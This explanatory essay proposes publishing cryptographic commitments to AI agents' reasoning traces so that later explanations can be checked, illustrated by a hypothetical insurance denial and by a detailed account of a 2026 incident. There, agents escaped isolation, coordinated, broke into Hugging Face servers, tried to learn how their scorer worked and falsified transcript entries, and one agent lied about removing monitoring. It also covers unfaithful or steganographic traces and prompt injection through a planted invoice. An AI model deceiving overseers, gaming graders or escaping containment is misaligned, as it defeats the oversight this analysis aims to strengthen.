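# Committing to AI reasoning traces when an agent acts, so that later explanations can be checked

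## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that plans, uses tools and works through a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Wee (2026), in *Trust by design*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, describes, for example, an office assistant that reads an inbox, drafts a reply, books a meeting and updates a task list without anyone approving the individual steps. Wee writes that the more autonomously such a system acts, the harder it becomes to reconstruct why it did a particular thing.

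The text a model generates while working is the obvious place to look for why an agent acted as it did. Most current models produce such text before they answer. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, says that the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and abandons what doesn't work before answering. An agent can do this again after each tool call, so a long task leaves a long text. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace or the chain of thought. The raw trace is the full text, as opposed to a summary that a user might see.

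A later explanation is an account of why the agent acted, given after the fact by the agent, the company running it or the company that made the model. It may differ from the trace even if nobody intends to deceive, because the agent may no longer have the trace. A language model works from the text that the software gives it. If someone asks it on Friday about something it did on Monday, it generates a new answer from whatever text is still there. For models older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI's default is to carry over the visible messages in a conversation but not the reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models use earlier reasoning by default, but only reasoning from the same model family. So if a company upgrades its model in March and asks it in April about a decision from February, the explanation may well come from a model that never had the original reasoning, though it will probably sound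 just as confident.

Some later explanations are false. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that an OpenAI agent migrating a program removed the program's connection to a monitoring system, then told the user that it hadn't. Anyone who looked at the changed program could catch that falsehood. A false account of why an agent did something is much harder to catch, because the changes an agent makes don't show its motives. OpenAI said that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for why its agents had weakened their monitoring. When a person writes the explanation, concern about their job or a lawsuit may also influence what they say.

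Under the proposal, software computes a short value, called a commitment, from the agent's raw trace as the agent acts. It publishes the commitment with a date in a place that the company running the agent can't alter. Nobody can learn anything useful about the text from the commitment, or feasibly find a different text that fits it. The trace stays sealed unless somebody disputes the action, in which case the company opens the commitment, meaning that it hands over the text along with what others need to check that it matches the published value. They can then compare the original reasoning with whatever the company has said since.

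*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a related fixed format for recording an agent's reasoning, with the rule "no durable state change without a record". Chang and Chang don't think a language model's own text amounts to reasoning, so their format sorts statements by type, separating "these two things go together" from "changing one would change the other". The proposal examined here is cruder because it takes the model's text as written. Their rule still works well here, where it means that the agent sends no payment and denies no claim until the cryptographic commitment exists. Chang and Chang use "commitment" differently, to mean an agent's decision to act.

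### A disputed insurance claim

In a hypothetical case, a homeowner claims $18,000 for water damage. The insurer's AI agent reviews the file and denies the claim. When the homeowner complains, the insurer explains that the policy excludes this kind of damage. But the agent had mentioned a monthly payout target in its reasoning trace, which the homeowner has never seen.

Two different questions come up here, and it is very easy to slide from one to the other.

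One question is consistency, meaning whether the insurer's explanation matches the trace. In this case consistency looks doubtful, because the insurer left out something the agent wrote down while deciding. How doubtful depends on the rest of the trace. Consistency is more doubtful if the trace mentions the target in the sentence before the denial than if it mentions the target once, after two pages on the exclusion.

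The other question is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the denial. The line about the target doesn't settle this. The model may have repeated the target simply because it was in the agent's instructions, and the exclusion would have led to a denial regardless. Or the trace could have discussed only the exclusion while the target still changed the decision. An archived trace can't show whether the target affected the decision, however well it is protected. Somebody would have to experiment, for instance by running the same claim many times with the target in the instructions and many times without it.

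A commitment bears directly only on consistency. It establishes which text the explanation must be compared with, but a person or a program still has to do the comparing. It takes further evidence to get from "the insurer has produced the verified reasoning" to "we know why the agent denied the claim", although the two statements sound similar.

### Who can see the trace

The developer makes the model, and the operator, here the insurer, deploys the agent. An auditor is an outside party who checks the record, such as an expert working for a regulator or a court. The person affected is the homeowner, who has little more than a denial letter.

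The insurer generally doesn't have the trace if it rents its model from one of the three leading American developers, even though the agent was working for the insurer. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on its recent models. No setting returns the raw trace, and an operator who tries to get the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may be refused. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement, with summaries for operators who switch them on. OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning text either.

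All three do give operators an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the operator's software can send back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it was. Green (2026), a professional cryptographer, had not known about these copies before looking into an error message, as described in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, so many insurers probably don't know about them either.

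Developers have reasons to keep reasoning traces secret. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that rivals harvest reasoning on an industrial scale to train their own models, which is called distillation, and that traces can contain private information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

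An insurer that holds only an encrypted trace can't delete the line about the payout target, because it can't read the trace. For its newest models, Anthropic's servers also check that an encrypted block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, so the insurer would struggle to pass off reasoning from another claim as part of this one. But that check exists to keep a conversation going, and it doesn't show a court when the model wrote the text. The insurer could still lose the block. It could also run the claim again, several times if necessary, and keep the trace that reads best. A commitment dated the day of the denial is meant to prevent the insurer from substituting a later trace.

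The developer holds the decryption key, and everyone else has to trust its claim that the text it decrypts is the text the model generated. An insurer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has the full raw trace and can edit it freely.

Auditors can see only the traces that someone agrees to show them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which followed the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, drew on a total of six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders regular access to raw traces. They cite as a precedent METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has received raw traces from developers under agreed terms. That is encouraging for large incidents, but $18,000 of water damage is too small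 a loss for anyone to send three researchers to a developer's office. The homeowner therefore needs to know whether the insurer or the developer has to hand over the text of the trace when asked.

### Three ways a record can fail

Somebody may change the record after the event. For example, a manager at the insurer might read the trace after a complaint and delete the line about the payout target. A commitment is a good defence against this, provided it covers the whole trace and somebody outside the company holds the published value.

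The record may also be false when written. For example, the trace may say that the agent compared the plumber's report with the policy wording when the agent never opened the report. In *Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log*, an essay on a personal blog, Pan points out that when a trace reports a successful check, the model may have run the check, skipped it and guessed, or run it and ignored the result, and the trace reads the same in each case. Pan proposes a separate log, produced by the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, that records the exact inputs, result, time and applicable permissions for every call. The insurer can also make the record false if its software edits the trace before computing the commitment, and the commitment to the edited text would still be valid.

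Even a word-for-word record of what the model generated may misrepresent the computation. Davies and Bearman distinguish three forms of this. In the insurance case, the model might have arrived at "deny" as soon as it had processed the file, then generated reasons to fit. Or it might have needed to generate text to reach a decision, even though the text doesn't describe the computation it helped carry out. Or the wording might carry information in a pattern that a human reader can't see, which is a form of steganography. A lawyer reading any of these traces would find an ordinary, sensible paragraph about policy exclusions.

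### The case for and the case against

The best argument for the proposal is that it commits the insurer to a trace before anyone has much reason to tamper with it. On the day the agent denies the claim, nobody at the insurer knows whether that denial will be disputed. A later complaint may give someone a reason to alter the trace, but a commitment made on the first day prevents them from doing so undetected. If no complaint comes, the commitment exposes nothing. Courts can already punish a party for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep (spoliation), but somebody must first notice that the evidence is gone. With a published commitment, the loss is hard to miss because the insurer can't produce the matching text.

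A trace also doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. Whatever went on inside the model, a line about a monthly payout target is decent evidence that somebody gave the agent one, and the homeowner's lawyer now knows to ask for the agent's instructions. Traces seem to be useful in this way in much bigger cases too. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring traces would likely have caught the agents behind the Hugging Face attack if it had been running.

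The strongest objection to the proposal is that the preserved trace may not show how the agent reached its decision. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that people increasingly use traces as audit logs for agents, and that these audits are unsound if the traces don't reflect the actual computation. The survey also raises the possibility that an attacker's prompt could steer an agent to a chosen conclusion through a coherent-looking trace. For example, a claimant who hid the right instructions in a repair invoice might get the agent to pay the $18,000 and record plausible reasons for doing so.

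Pan goes further and tries to quantify how little a trace is worth, using an Anthropic experiment in which an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acknowledged a planted hint only about a quarter of the time. The experiment doesn't really support such an estimate, because it measured how often one model kept quiet about one kind of influence, not how often traces are wrong. The trend in newer models is more worrying for the proposal, because an archive started today could fill with traces that explain less and less. Davies and Bearman track monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect what the model does. They quote OpenAI's admission of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026 that can also complete many more tasks without a trace. Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though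 it still describes the traces as legible and informative.

The seal could even do harm. If the payout target in the insurance case had swayed the model but the trace discussed only the exclusion, the check would still succeed when the insurer opened its commitment, and the explanation would agree with the trace. The homeowner would then be worse off than if there had been no record.

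## What investigators found in the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the others. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that got stuck began leaving each other messages in software they shared, and they got onto the internet through it. There they found passwords belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's servers, ran commands on 41 of its machines and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on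 July 20 and announced it on July 21.

The incident is a good test for the proposal because outsiders later audited the agents' reasoning traces, and their findings don't quite match the company's explanation. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them mainly hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the automated scorer worked, because they could already generate the right answers but lacked a way to make those answers look honestly earned. An AI model sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, and that the scorer was the main motive for around 60. The researchers had no time to check this sorting carefully. Someone who read only OpenAI's explanation would probably get the main motive wrong, though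 the explanation isn't exactly false.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They visited OpenAI three times between July 29 and August 16. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. Each transcript contained one agent's raw reasoning trace, its actions and their results.

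OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face. They looked for the agents that had written those 15 and found three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had posted them.

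The test worked only because the researchers had two records of the same events and could compare them. The homeowner with the denied insurance claim has no message board to check the agent's trace against. The researchers learned only on their third visit, through a wider search, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, and used those to estimate when the other actions happened. When they tested this by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it, they were typically off by about 12 seconds, although their worst estimate was off by around nine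 hours.

The three researchers couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

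### What the agents did to their own records

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, but expecting one was enough to get the agents interested in what the scorer would see. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think this is an underestimate. Looser counts, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, came to around 50%.

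Some of the tampering worked. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that were false from the moment the system wrote them, because the recorded action or result isn't what happened. Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test, and they saw no agent use a false entry to pass its exercise. They know that their AI reviewers missed several cases. A very good forgery might not be visible in a transcript, but the researchers argue that if there were any, they would expect to see some partly convincing ones too, and they saw none.

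Agents were much less successful at changing entries already in the record. They often tried to delete or rewrite evidence of cheating, but the copies they could reach were local, and they usually recognised that these weren't the real transcripts. The researchers found no agent that had managed to edit a past entry in the real transcripts by July 13, the end of the period they studied.

When an agent's computer reset, the latest part of its transcript could still be lost, along with the agent's memory of it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the message board. One agent came across its own messages and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. If someone had asked it to explain those messages, it would have answered without any memory of why it sent them.

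The agents mostly left their reasoning text alone. A search of all the transcripts found no evidence that they planned to doctor it to fool the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The researchers aren't sure why. One possibility they raise is that the models never learned to account for who might read their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train them on it. OpenAI also found the models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer.

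Agents falsified the record of their actions, but the reasoning beside it often revealed this. One agent, for example, wrote "It works!" after a successful test. This is encouraging for a scheme built on reasoning traces, and it casts some doubt on Pan's suggestion that auditors should look to a log of tool calls instead. But it would be rash to rely on agents being this open, because the researchers would have been less likely to notice a forged entry if the agent had written nothing about it.

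OpenAI's report says that no attempt the company observed to manipulate the record of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That is hard to reconcile with the 7%, because Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The claim and the finding could both be true if the graders and monitors read a different log. OpenAI doesn't explain the apparent conflict, although it had reviewed the researchers' draft before the two reports came out on the same day. If OpenAI had committed to each log separately, an outsider could at least determine whether the researchers and the graders had read the same text.

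### What a commitment would have added

Even if OpenAI had committed to every transcript as the agents worked and published the commitments outside the company, all 96 falsified transcripts would have passed the check, because their entries were false before the software computed any commitment. Preventing false entries is a security engineering problem, since cryptography can't correct them afterwards. The software that records actions has to run where the agent can't reach it.

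The agents ran into a small version of this problem. On July 13, after one of them accidentally posted under another's name, they started signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and signed 429 messages that day. A signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but it couldn't show that the message was true. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

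Commitments would have done nothing about the known tampering that succeeded, and they would have prevented a kind of tampering that apparently failed anyway. But the finding that no agent edited past entries covers only the period up to July 13. Over the next six days, agents gained administrator control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI didn't hand over any transcripts until the end of the month. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that agents altered logs in between. They have a similar worry about the message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20, after agents had gained the kind of access that would make editing it feasible.

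If commitments to the transcripts had been published by July 13, the researchers could have checked each transcript against its published value and known whether it had changed since. This check only works if the values are published somewhere (the anchor) that neither the agents nor the company can alter. The agents might also have compromised an anchor on OpenAI's own servers.

The same check would have applied to OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, the three visiting researchers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, and there's no particular reason to doubt it. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and the public has no other evidence that the transcripts weren't altered. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it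 happened. Commitments made as the agents ran would therefore have predated any reason for someone at OpenAI to alter the transcripts.

Completeness is harder to check. A public list with one commitment for every run would have shown the researchers how many transcripts existed, and OpenAI couldn't have removed one unnoticed. But tens of thousands of agents ran, and a list of sealed transcripts wouldn't have shown which 1,300 to ask for. OpenAI, or someone it gave access to, would still have had to search the transcripts. Commitments also can't recover the text lost in resets, but if the software had made one at every step, the gaps would have been obvious and the researchers wouldn't have had to look for clock readings to find them.

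None of this bears on whether the traces were faithful. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so the researchers couldn't query it. They could read that an agent joined the attack to learn about the scorer, but they couldn't rerun the agent without that motive to see whether it would still have joined. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for locking the model away, but a company that wants outsiders to be able to test its agents' stated reasons has to keep both the model and the traces available to them.

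### The argument over access

OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could study and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI had investigated itself. OpenAI could remove anything from the public report that wasn't already public, except a description of the general terms of the researchers' visit. It limited them to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, citing intellectual property. Their private report to the company had over 100, so the public version paraphrases some of the reasoning. The researchers state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

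Critics objected that the investigation would not be called independent in any other industry. In their view, OpenAI had too much control over the text, the team was too small for the job, and its members had a reason to be polite to OpenAI, which can decline to invite them next time. Some thought it absurd to have a model that took part in the attack read the evidence. One critic argued that the researchers should have publicly withdrawn once they saw that agents had been coordinating before the main period under study. Others want the law to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that air crash investigators have.

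Wijk and colleagues had anticipated some of this in the report. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also stress that OpenAI gave them more data when they asked, and call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

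This candid defence concedes much of what the critics say. METR itself had wanted more, and in late July it proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But even the restricted access produced a lot of information. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's own report left the most pressing questions mostly unanswered, and was astonished by how much the outsiders' report revealed. The 7% figure, for example, comes from the outsiders. The relationship that METR was protecting also seems to have led to further work. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system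 and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

Commitments would have answered only one of the critics' complaints, the reliance on OpenAI for the integrity of the data. They wouldn't have expanded the scope beyond seven questions and thirty excerpts, but they could have made that narrow scope matter less in the long run. If a court or regulator with stronger powers ever asks for those transcripts, it will have to take OpenAI's word that they are the same ones the agents produced in July. Commitments made at the time would have allowed it to check.

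## How a cryptographic commitment works and what it proves

A court checking OpenAI's transcripts against commitments from July would have needed the transcripts, some random numbers that OpenAI had kept, and a hash function. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma flips about half the bits in no discernible pattern.

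Nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a given SHA-256 hash, or to find two different texts with the same hash (a collision). Collisions must exist because there are more possible texts than hashes, but nobody has found one for SHA-256.

The usual way to build a commitment from a hash function is

C = H(r || m)

where m is the text, r is a nonce of 256 random bits, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the software writes the nonce and the text one after the other. C is the value that the operator publishes.

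### Committing and opening

A real trace may run to thousands of words, but the procedure is the same for one line. Suppose the agent's record of the homeowner's claim is:

> claim 4417; pay $0; reason 31: exclusion applies, payout target noted

On the day of the denial, the insurer's software does the following:

1. It saves the line exactly as the agent generated it.
2. It draws a fresh nonce from the computer's secure random number generator.
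3. It joins the nonce to the line and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result.
4. It publishes the hash with a date, and keeps the line and the nonce secret.

Eight months later the homeowner sues, and the insurer opens the commitment:

5. It gives the line and the nonce to the auditor.
6. The auditor joins them, computes the hash on their own computer and compares it with the published value.

If the two hashes match, the line hasn't changed since the day of the denial. The auditor needs no password and doesn't have to trust the insurer's software. If a manager has since deleted "payout target noted", the hashes won't match. They also won't match if a database has removed a double space, so an honest insurer can fail the check through sloppy storage.

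The nonce should have a fixed length. Otherwise the insurer could move the boundary between nonce and text, for example by treating the first few characters of the text as the end of the nonce. The joined string and its hash would stay the same, but the auditor would read a different record.

### Binding

A commitment is binding if nobody can open it to a different text. How hard it is to break the binding depends on when somebody decides to cheat. A manager who reads the trace after a complaint and wants to change it has to match a value that is already public. The manager can rewrite a line and try one nonce after another, but should expect to need about 2^256 attempts.

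An insurer that plans to cheat from the start has an easier job, because it doesn't have to match a hash it has already published. It can write an honest line and a convenient one, hash each with a huge number of different nonces, and look for a hash that both lines produce. Similarly, a group of 23 people has a roughly even chance of including two with the same birthday, because it contains 253 pairs. With q hashes there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^256, so a match becomes likely once q is around 2^128.

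Finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force would take about 3.4 × 10^38 hashes. A machine computing a billion trillion hashes every second would need roughly 11 billion years. Binding therefore depends on collision resistance, the assumption that nobody has a much faster method. Nobody has proved this for SHA-256, but cryptographers have been trying to break it since 2001 and have published no collision for the full function.

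### Hiding

A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing useful about the text. A hash without a nonce can fail badly at this. Suppose the insurer pays claims in steps of $100, from $0 to $99,900, and its agent chooses from 50 standard reasons. With 1,000 possible amounts and 50 reasons, each claim has only 50,000 possible records. A former employee who knows the format can hash them all on a laptop in well under a second and see which one matches the published value.

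Longer traces are harder to guess, but relying on their length would be unwise because someone with the same model and claim file could run the agent many times and hash each result.

With a secret 256-bit nonce, guessing the line is no longer enough, because each of the 50,000 lines could be paired with any of 2^256 nonces. But the nonce has to be unpredictable. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that a team from Anthropic traced the seeds behind a set of standard elliptic curves, which are used in encryption and digital signatures, to an ordinary random number generator initialized from the computer's clock. The earlier account was that Jerry Solinas produced the seeds in 1997 by hashing English sentences that he later forgot.

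This did no harm to the curves, because the seeds were public anyway, but a nonce made this way would be easy to guess. A day has 86,400 seconds, so anyone who knew the date of the denial would need at most 50,000 × 86,400, or about 4.3 billion, guesses, which a good graphics card can try in seconds. The insurer also needs a new nonce for every record, because opening one record in court would reveal the nonce for any others that shared it.

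Collision resistance doesn't guarantee hiding. A function that returned the last word of its input followed by the SHA-256 hash would be just as collision-resistant, but it would reveal the last word of every trace. Hiding also depends on the assumption that the hash looks random to anyone who lacks the nonce. Nobody has found a reason to doubt this for SHA-256.

### Pedersen commitments

The cryptographer Torben Pedersen proposed another kind of commitment in 1991:

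C = g^m h^r

Here m and r are numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. The values g and h are public, but the scheme depends on nobody knowing the number x for which h = g^x. Modern versions use elliptic curves instead of this arithmetic but work the same way.

In a toy version of the scheme, g = 2, h = 3, and each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The number 1 stands for "deny" and 0 for "pay". The insurer denies the claim with the nonce 5, so it computes 2^1 × 3^5 = 486 and publishes the remainder, 3. But 2^0 × 3^1 is also 3, so the same commitment could have come from "pay" with the nonce 1. Each decision has exactly one nonce between 0 and 10 that leads to 3. If the insurer picks its nonce at random, an observer can learn nothing about the decision from the published 3, no matter how much computing power the observer has,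 a property cryptographers call unconditional hiding.

Binding is much more fragile. In the toy version the insurer can easily find the other nonce and open the commitment as "pay". With numbers hundreds of digits long, it would have to find x. To see why, suppose the insurer can open C both as m with nonce r and as m′ with nonce r′. Then g^m h^r = g^m′ h^r′, and rearranging gives

x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r)

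where the division also wraps around, at 11 in the toy version. So anyone who can open a commitment two ways can calculate x. Finding x from g and h is the discrete logarithm problem, and binding holds only as long as that problem is hard. It also fails if whoever chose h knew x all along.

Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two committed numbers. The insurer could commit to each payout and later prove the month's total without revealing any individual claim, which might matter a lot in a dispute about a payout target. A reasoning trace isn't a number, so the insurer would have to hash it first, and binding would then depend on the hash function as well as on the discrete logarithm problem. A plain hash commitment is therefore simpler and safer for traces.

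### Why no scheme is perfect at both

No commitment scheme can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. Suppose a scheme is unconditionally hiding, and the insurer publishes a commitment C to "deny". There must be some nonce that produces C from "pay", because otherwise an observer with unlimited computing power could try every nonce with "pay", find that none works, and conclude that the decision was "deny". But an insurer with unlimited computing power could find that nonce by the same search and open C as "pay", so the scheme isn't unconditionally binding.

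An evidence record should favour binding over hiding. A hiding failure may expose something about a homeowner's claim to outsiders, but if binding fails, the insurer can produce whatever reasoning suits it and the record is useless as evidence.

However, a commitment to a long trace can be unconditionally binding only if it is about as long as the trace itself. A 256-bit commitment is too short, because there are far more possible traces than 256-bit values. In practice, then, favouring binding means choosing the scheme whose binding rests on the safest assumption. Hash functions are a good choice because the known quantum attacks on SHA-256 are far less serious than the threat to Pedersen commitments, whose binding a large quantum computer would break by solving the discrete logarithm problem.

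There is a decent case for favouring hiding instead, because an insurer can renew binding by committing again with a better algorithm before the old one fails, but nobody can take back a published value that has started to leak information. A hash commitment weakens hiding very little. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, an observer with unlimited computing power could rule out about 37% of the wrong lines, because no 256-bit nonce would combine with them to produce the published hash. That would still leave more than 31,000 candidates for the homeowner's record. Doubling the nonce to 512 bits adds 32 bytes and removes almost all of this leak.

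### What the date proves

A commitment in the insurer's own files isn't evidence of when the insurer made it. The insurer can get a trusted timestamp by sending C to an outside timestamping authority, which attaches the current time and digitally signs the two together. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it. The authority never sees the trace, but it could misstate the time, so it helps to publish C at an independent anchor as well.

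A dated commitment that opens correctly proves that the revealed text existed by the recorded time. Otherwise, someone would have had to find a text afterwards that matched the existing hash, which is infeasible.

The text could be much older than the commitment. The insurer could write a careful paragraph about policy exclusions in January and commit to it for every denial until June. To show that a record was completed recently, the software can include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest output of a public service that publishes random numbers every minute. This proves that the record was completed after that number was published, but the insurer could still have pasted in an old paragraph.

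The commitment also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. If a person had typed it, the hash would be just as valid. Evidence of authorship has to come from another source, for instance a developer that signs each trace as its servers generate it. The commitment doesn't show that the text is true either. The 96 falsified transcripts at OpenAI, if committed, would all have matched their hashes. Nothing in the commitment shows that the text is complete. If the software commits only to the last page of a ten-page trace, that page will pass the check, and the auditor may never learn about the other nine.

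### The insurer that commits to several accounts

The most awkward gap is that the insurer can make more than one valid commitment. On the day of the denial, it could commit to one account that relies on the exclusion, another that says the homeowner reported the damage too late, and a third that says the plumber's report was inadequate. It publishes all three commitments. When the homeowner sues, the insurer opens the commitment to whichever account its lawyers prefer and never mentions the others. The cryptography has still worked as designed, since each commitment is binding and correctly dated.

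This fraud takes very little computation. If the insurer has 50 standard reasons, 50 commitments cover every explanation it might want to give, and a laptop can compute them in less than a millisecond. The hiding property makes the fraud harder to detect, because nobody can tell from the published values that they concern the same claim.

The remedy is to allow exactly one numbered commitment per action. The number has to be published next to the committed value. If it appeared only inside the sealed text, the insurer could commit to three texts that all carried the number 4417, and nobody would notice. With public numbers, a second entry for 4417 is obvious, and so is a gap between 4416 and 4418. To correct a record, the insurer can add a new entry that refers to the old one, which stays in place.

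The number also has to be tied to the action, so under Chang and Chang's rule the payment system should not act on a claim until it has the number of a published commitment. The insurer could also print the number and the commitment on the denial letter, in about a line and a half of text. The homeowner would then have a copy of the commitment, which is the value that most needs to be protected from changes by the insurer.

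If the software numbers only actions, the insurer can rerun the claim and commit only to the trace that reads best. Numbering each run when it starts is better, because abandoned runs then leave entries too. The insurer could still do practice runs outside the numbered system, and no commitment would reveal them. But if it rents its model, the model's developer has its own count of the requests, which an auditor could compare with the run numbers.

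### How records age

Lawsuits can come years after the event, and by then the cryptographic algorithm used for a commitment may no longer be secure. SHA-1, an older hash function, was still widely used in 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They needed about 2^63 computations, compared with about 2^80 expected for the birthday method.

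A collision attack lets someone prepare two texts that match one new commitment, so people have to stop making commitments with that hash function. Old records are less exposed, because forging an honest commitment from 2010 means finding a second text that matches its fixed value, which is much harder. Nobody has managed this for SHA-1. If someone found a way to do it, every old record that used the function would become open to forgery.

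Dates are more vulnerable, because they usually depend on a signature. If someone learns to forge the timestamping authority's signature in 2031, a manager could write a new trace, compute a commitment to it and attach a timestamp from 2026 that passes verification. The original commitment would still be binding, but a court would have two records with equally convincing dates.

The defence is to renew records while the old algorithms still hold:

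1. If only the signature is weakening, the insurer sends the old timestamp to an authority that uses a stronger signature. The new timestamp proves that the old one existed before anyone could forge it.
2. If the hash function is weakening, the insurer takes the text, the nonce, the old commitment and the old timestamp, hashes all of them together with a stronger function, and gets a timestamp for the result.

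Rehashing only the old commitment wouldn't be enough in the second case, because a forger could still find a different text that fits it. Somebody therefore has to keep the text available for as long as the record needs renewing. An auditor later goes through the timestamps in order and checks that each was made while the algorithms behind the previous one were still sound.

All of this has to happen before the break, because afterwards a forged record can be renewed as easily as a real one. The insurer therefore depends on somebody announcing the weakness in time.

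### The December 2026 announcements

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also wrote that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

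They didn't name an algorithm. Neither did ONCD, NSA and CISA, the US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity policy, codebreaking and civilian cyber defence, in their December 2 statement. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they haven't said whether the affected standards are only weaker or completely broken.

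Outside experts have had to work from hints. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, looked at the algorithms the NSA told organisations to check for in their signatures, certificates and key exchanges. The NSA's examples include nearly all elliptic curves, but leave out two of the larger ones, P-384 and P-521, as well as RSA, an older method based on multiplying large primes. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reaches a similar view in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), but calls it reading tea leaves. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays the security writer Bruce Schneier's claim that a reliable source told him the 256-bit curve P-256 had been broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most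 people do.

Anthropic and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention hash functions, so it gives no reason to think that SHA-256 is weaker than before. It doesn't show that SHA-256 is secure either, but it offers some indirect reassurance. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If the companies had found a practical way to produce a text for a given SHA-256 hash, it would be hard to say that NIST's standards were unaffected. However, SLH-DSA's designers avoided relying on collision resistance, so the statement gives much less reassurance about collisions. The reassurance is therefore stronger for honest records that already exist than for new ones from an insurer that plans to cheat.

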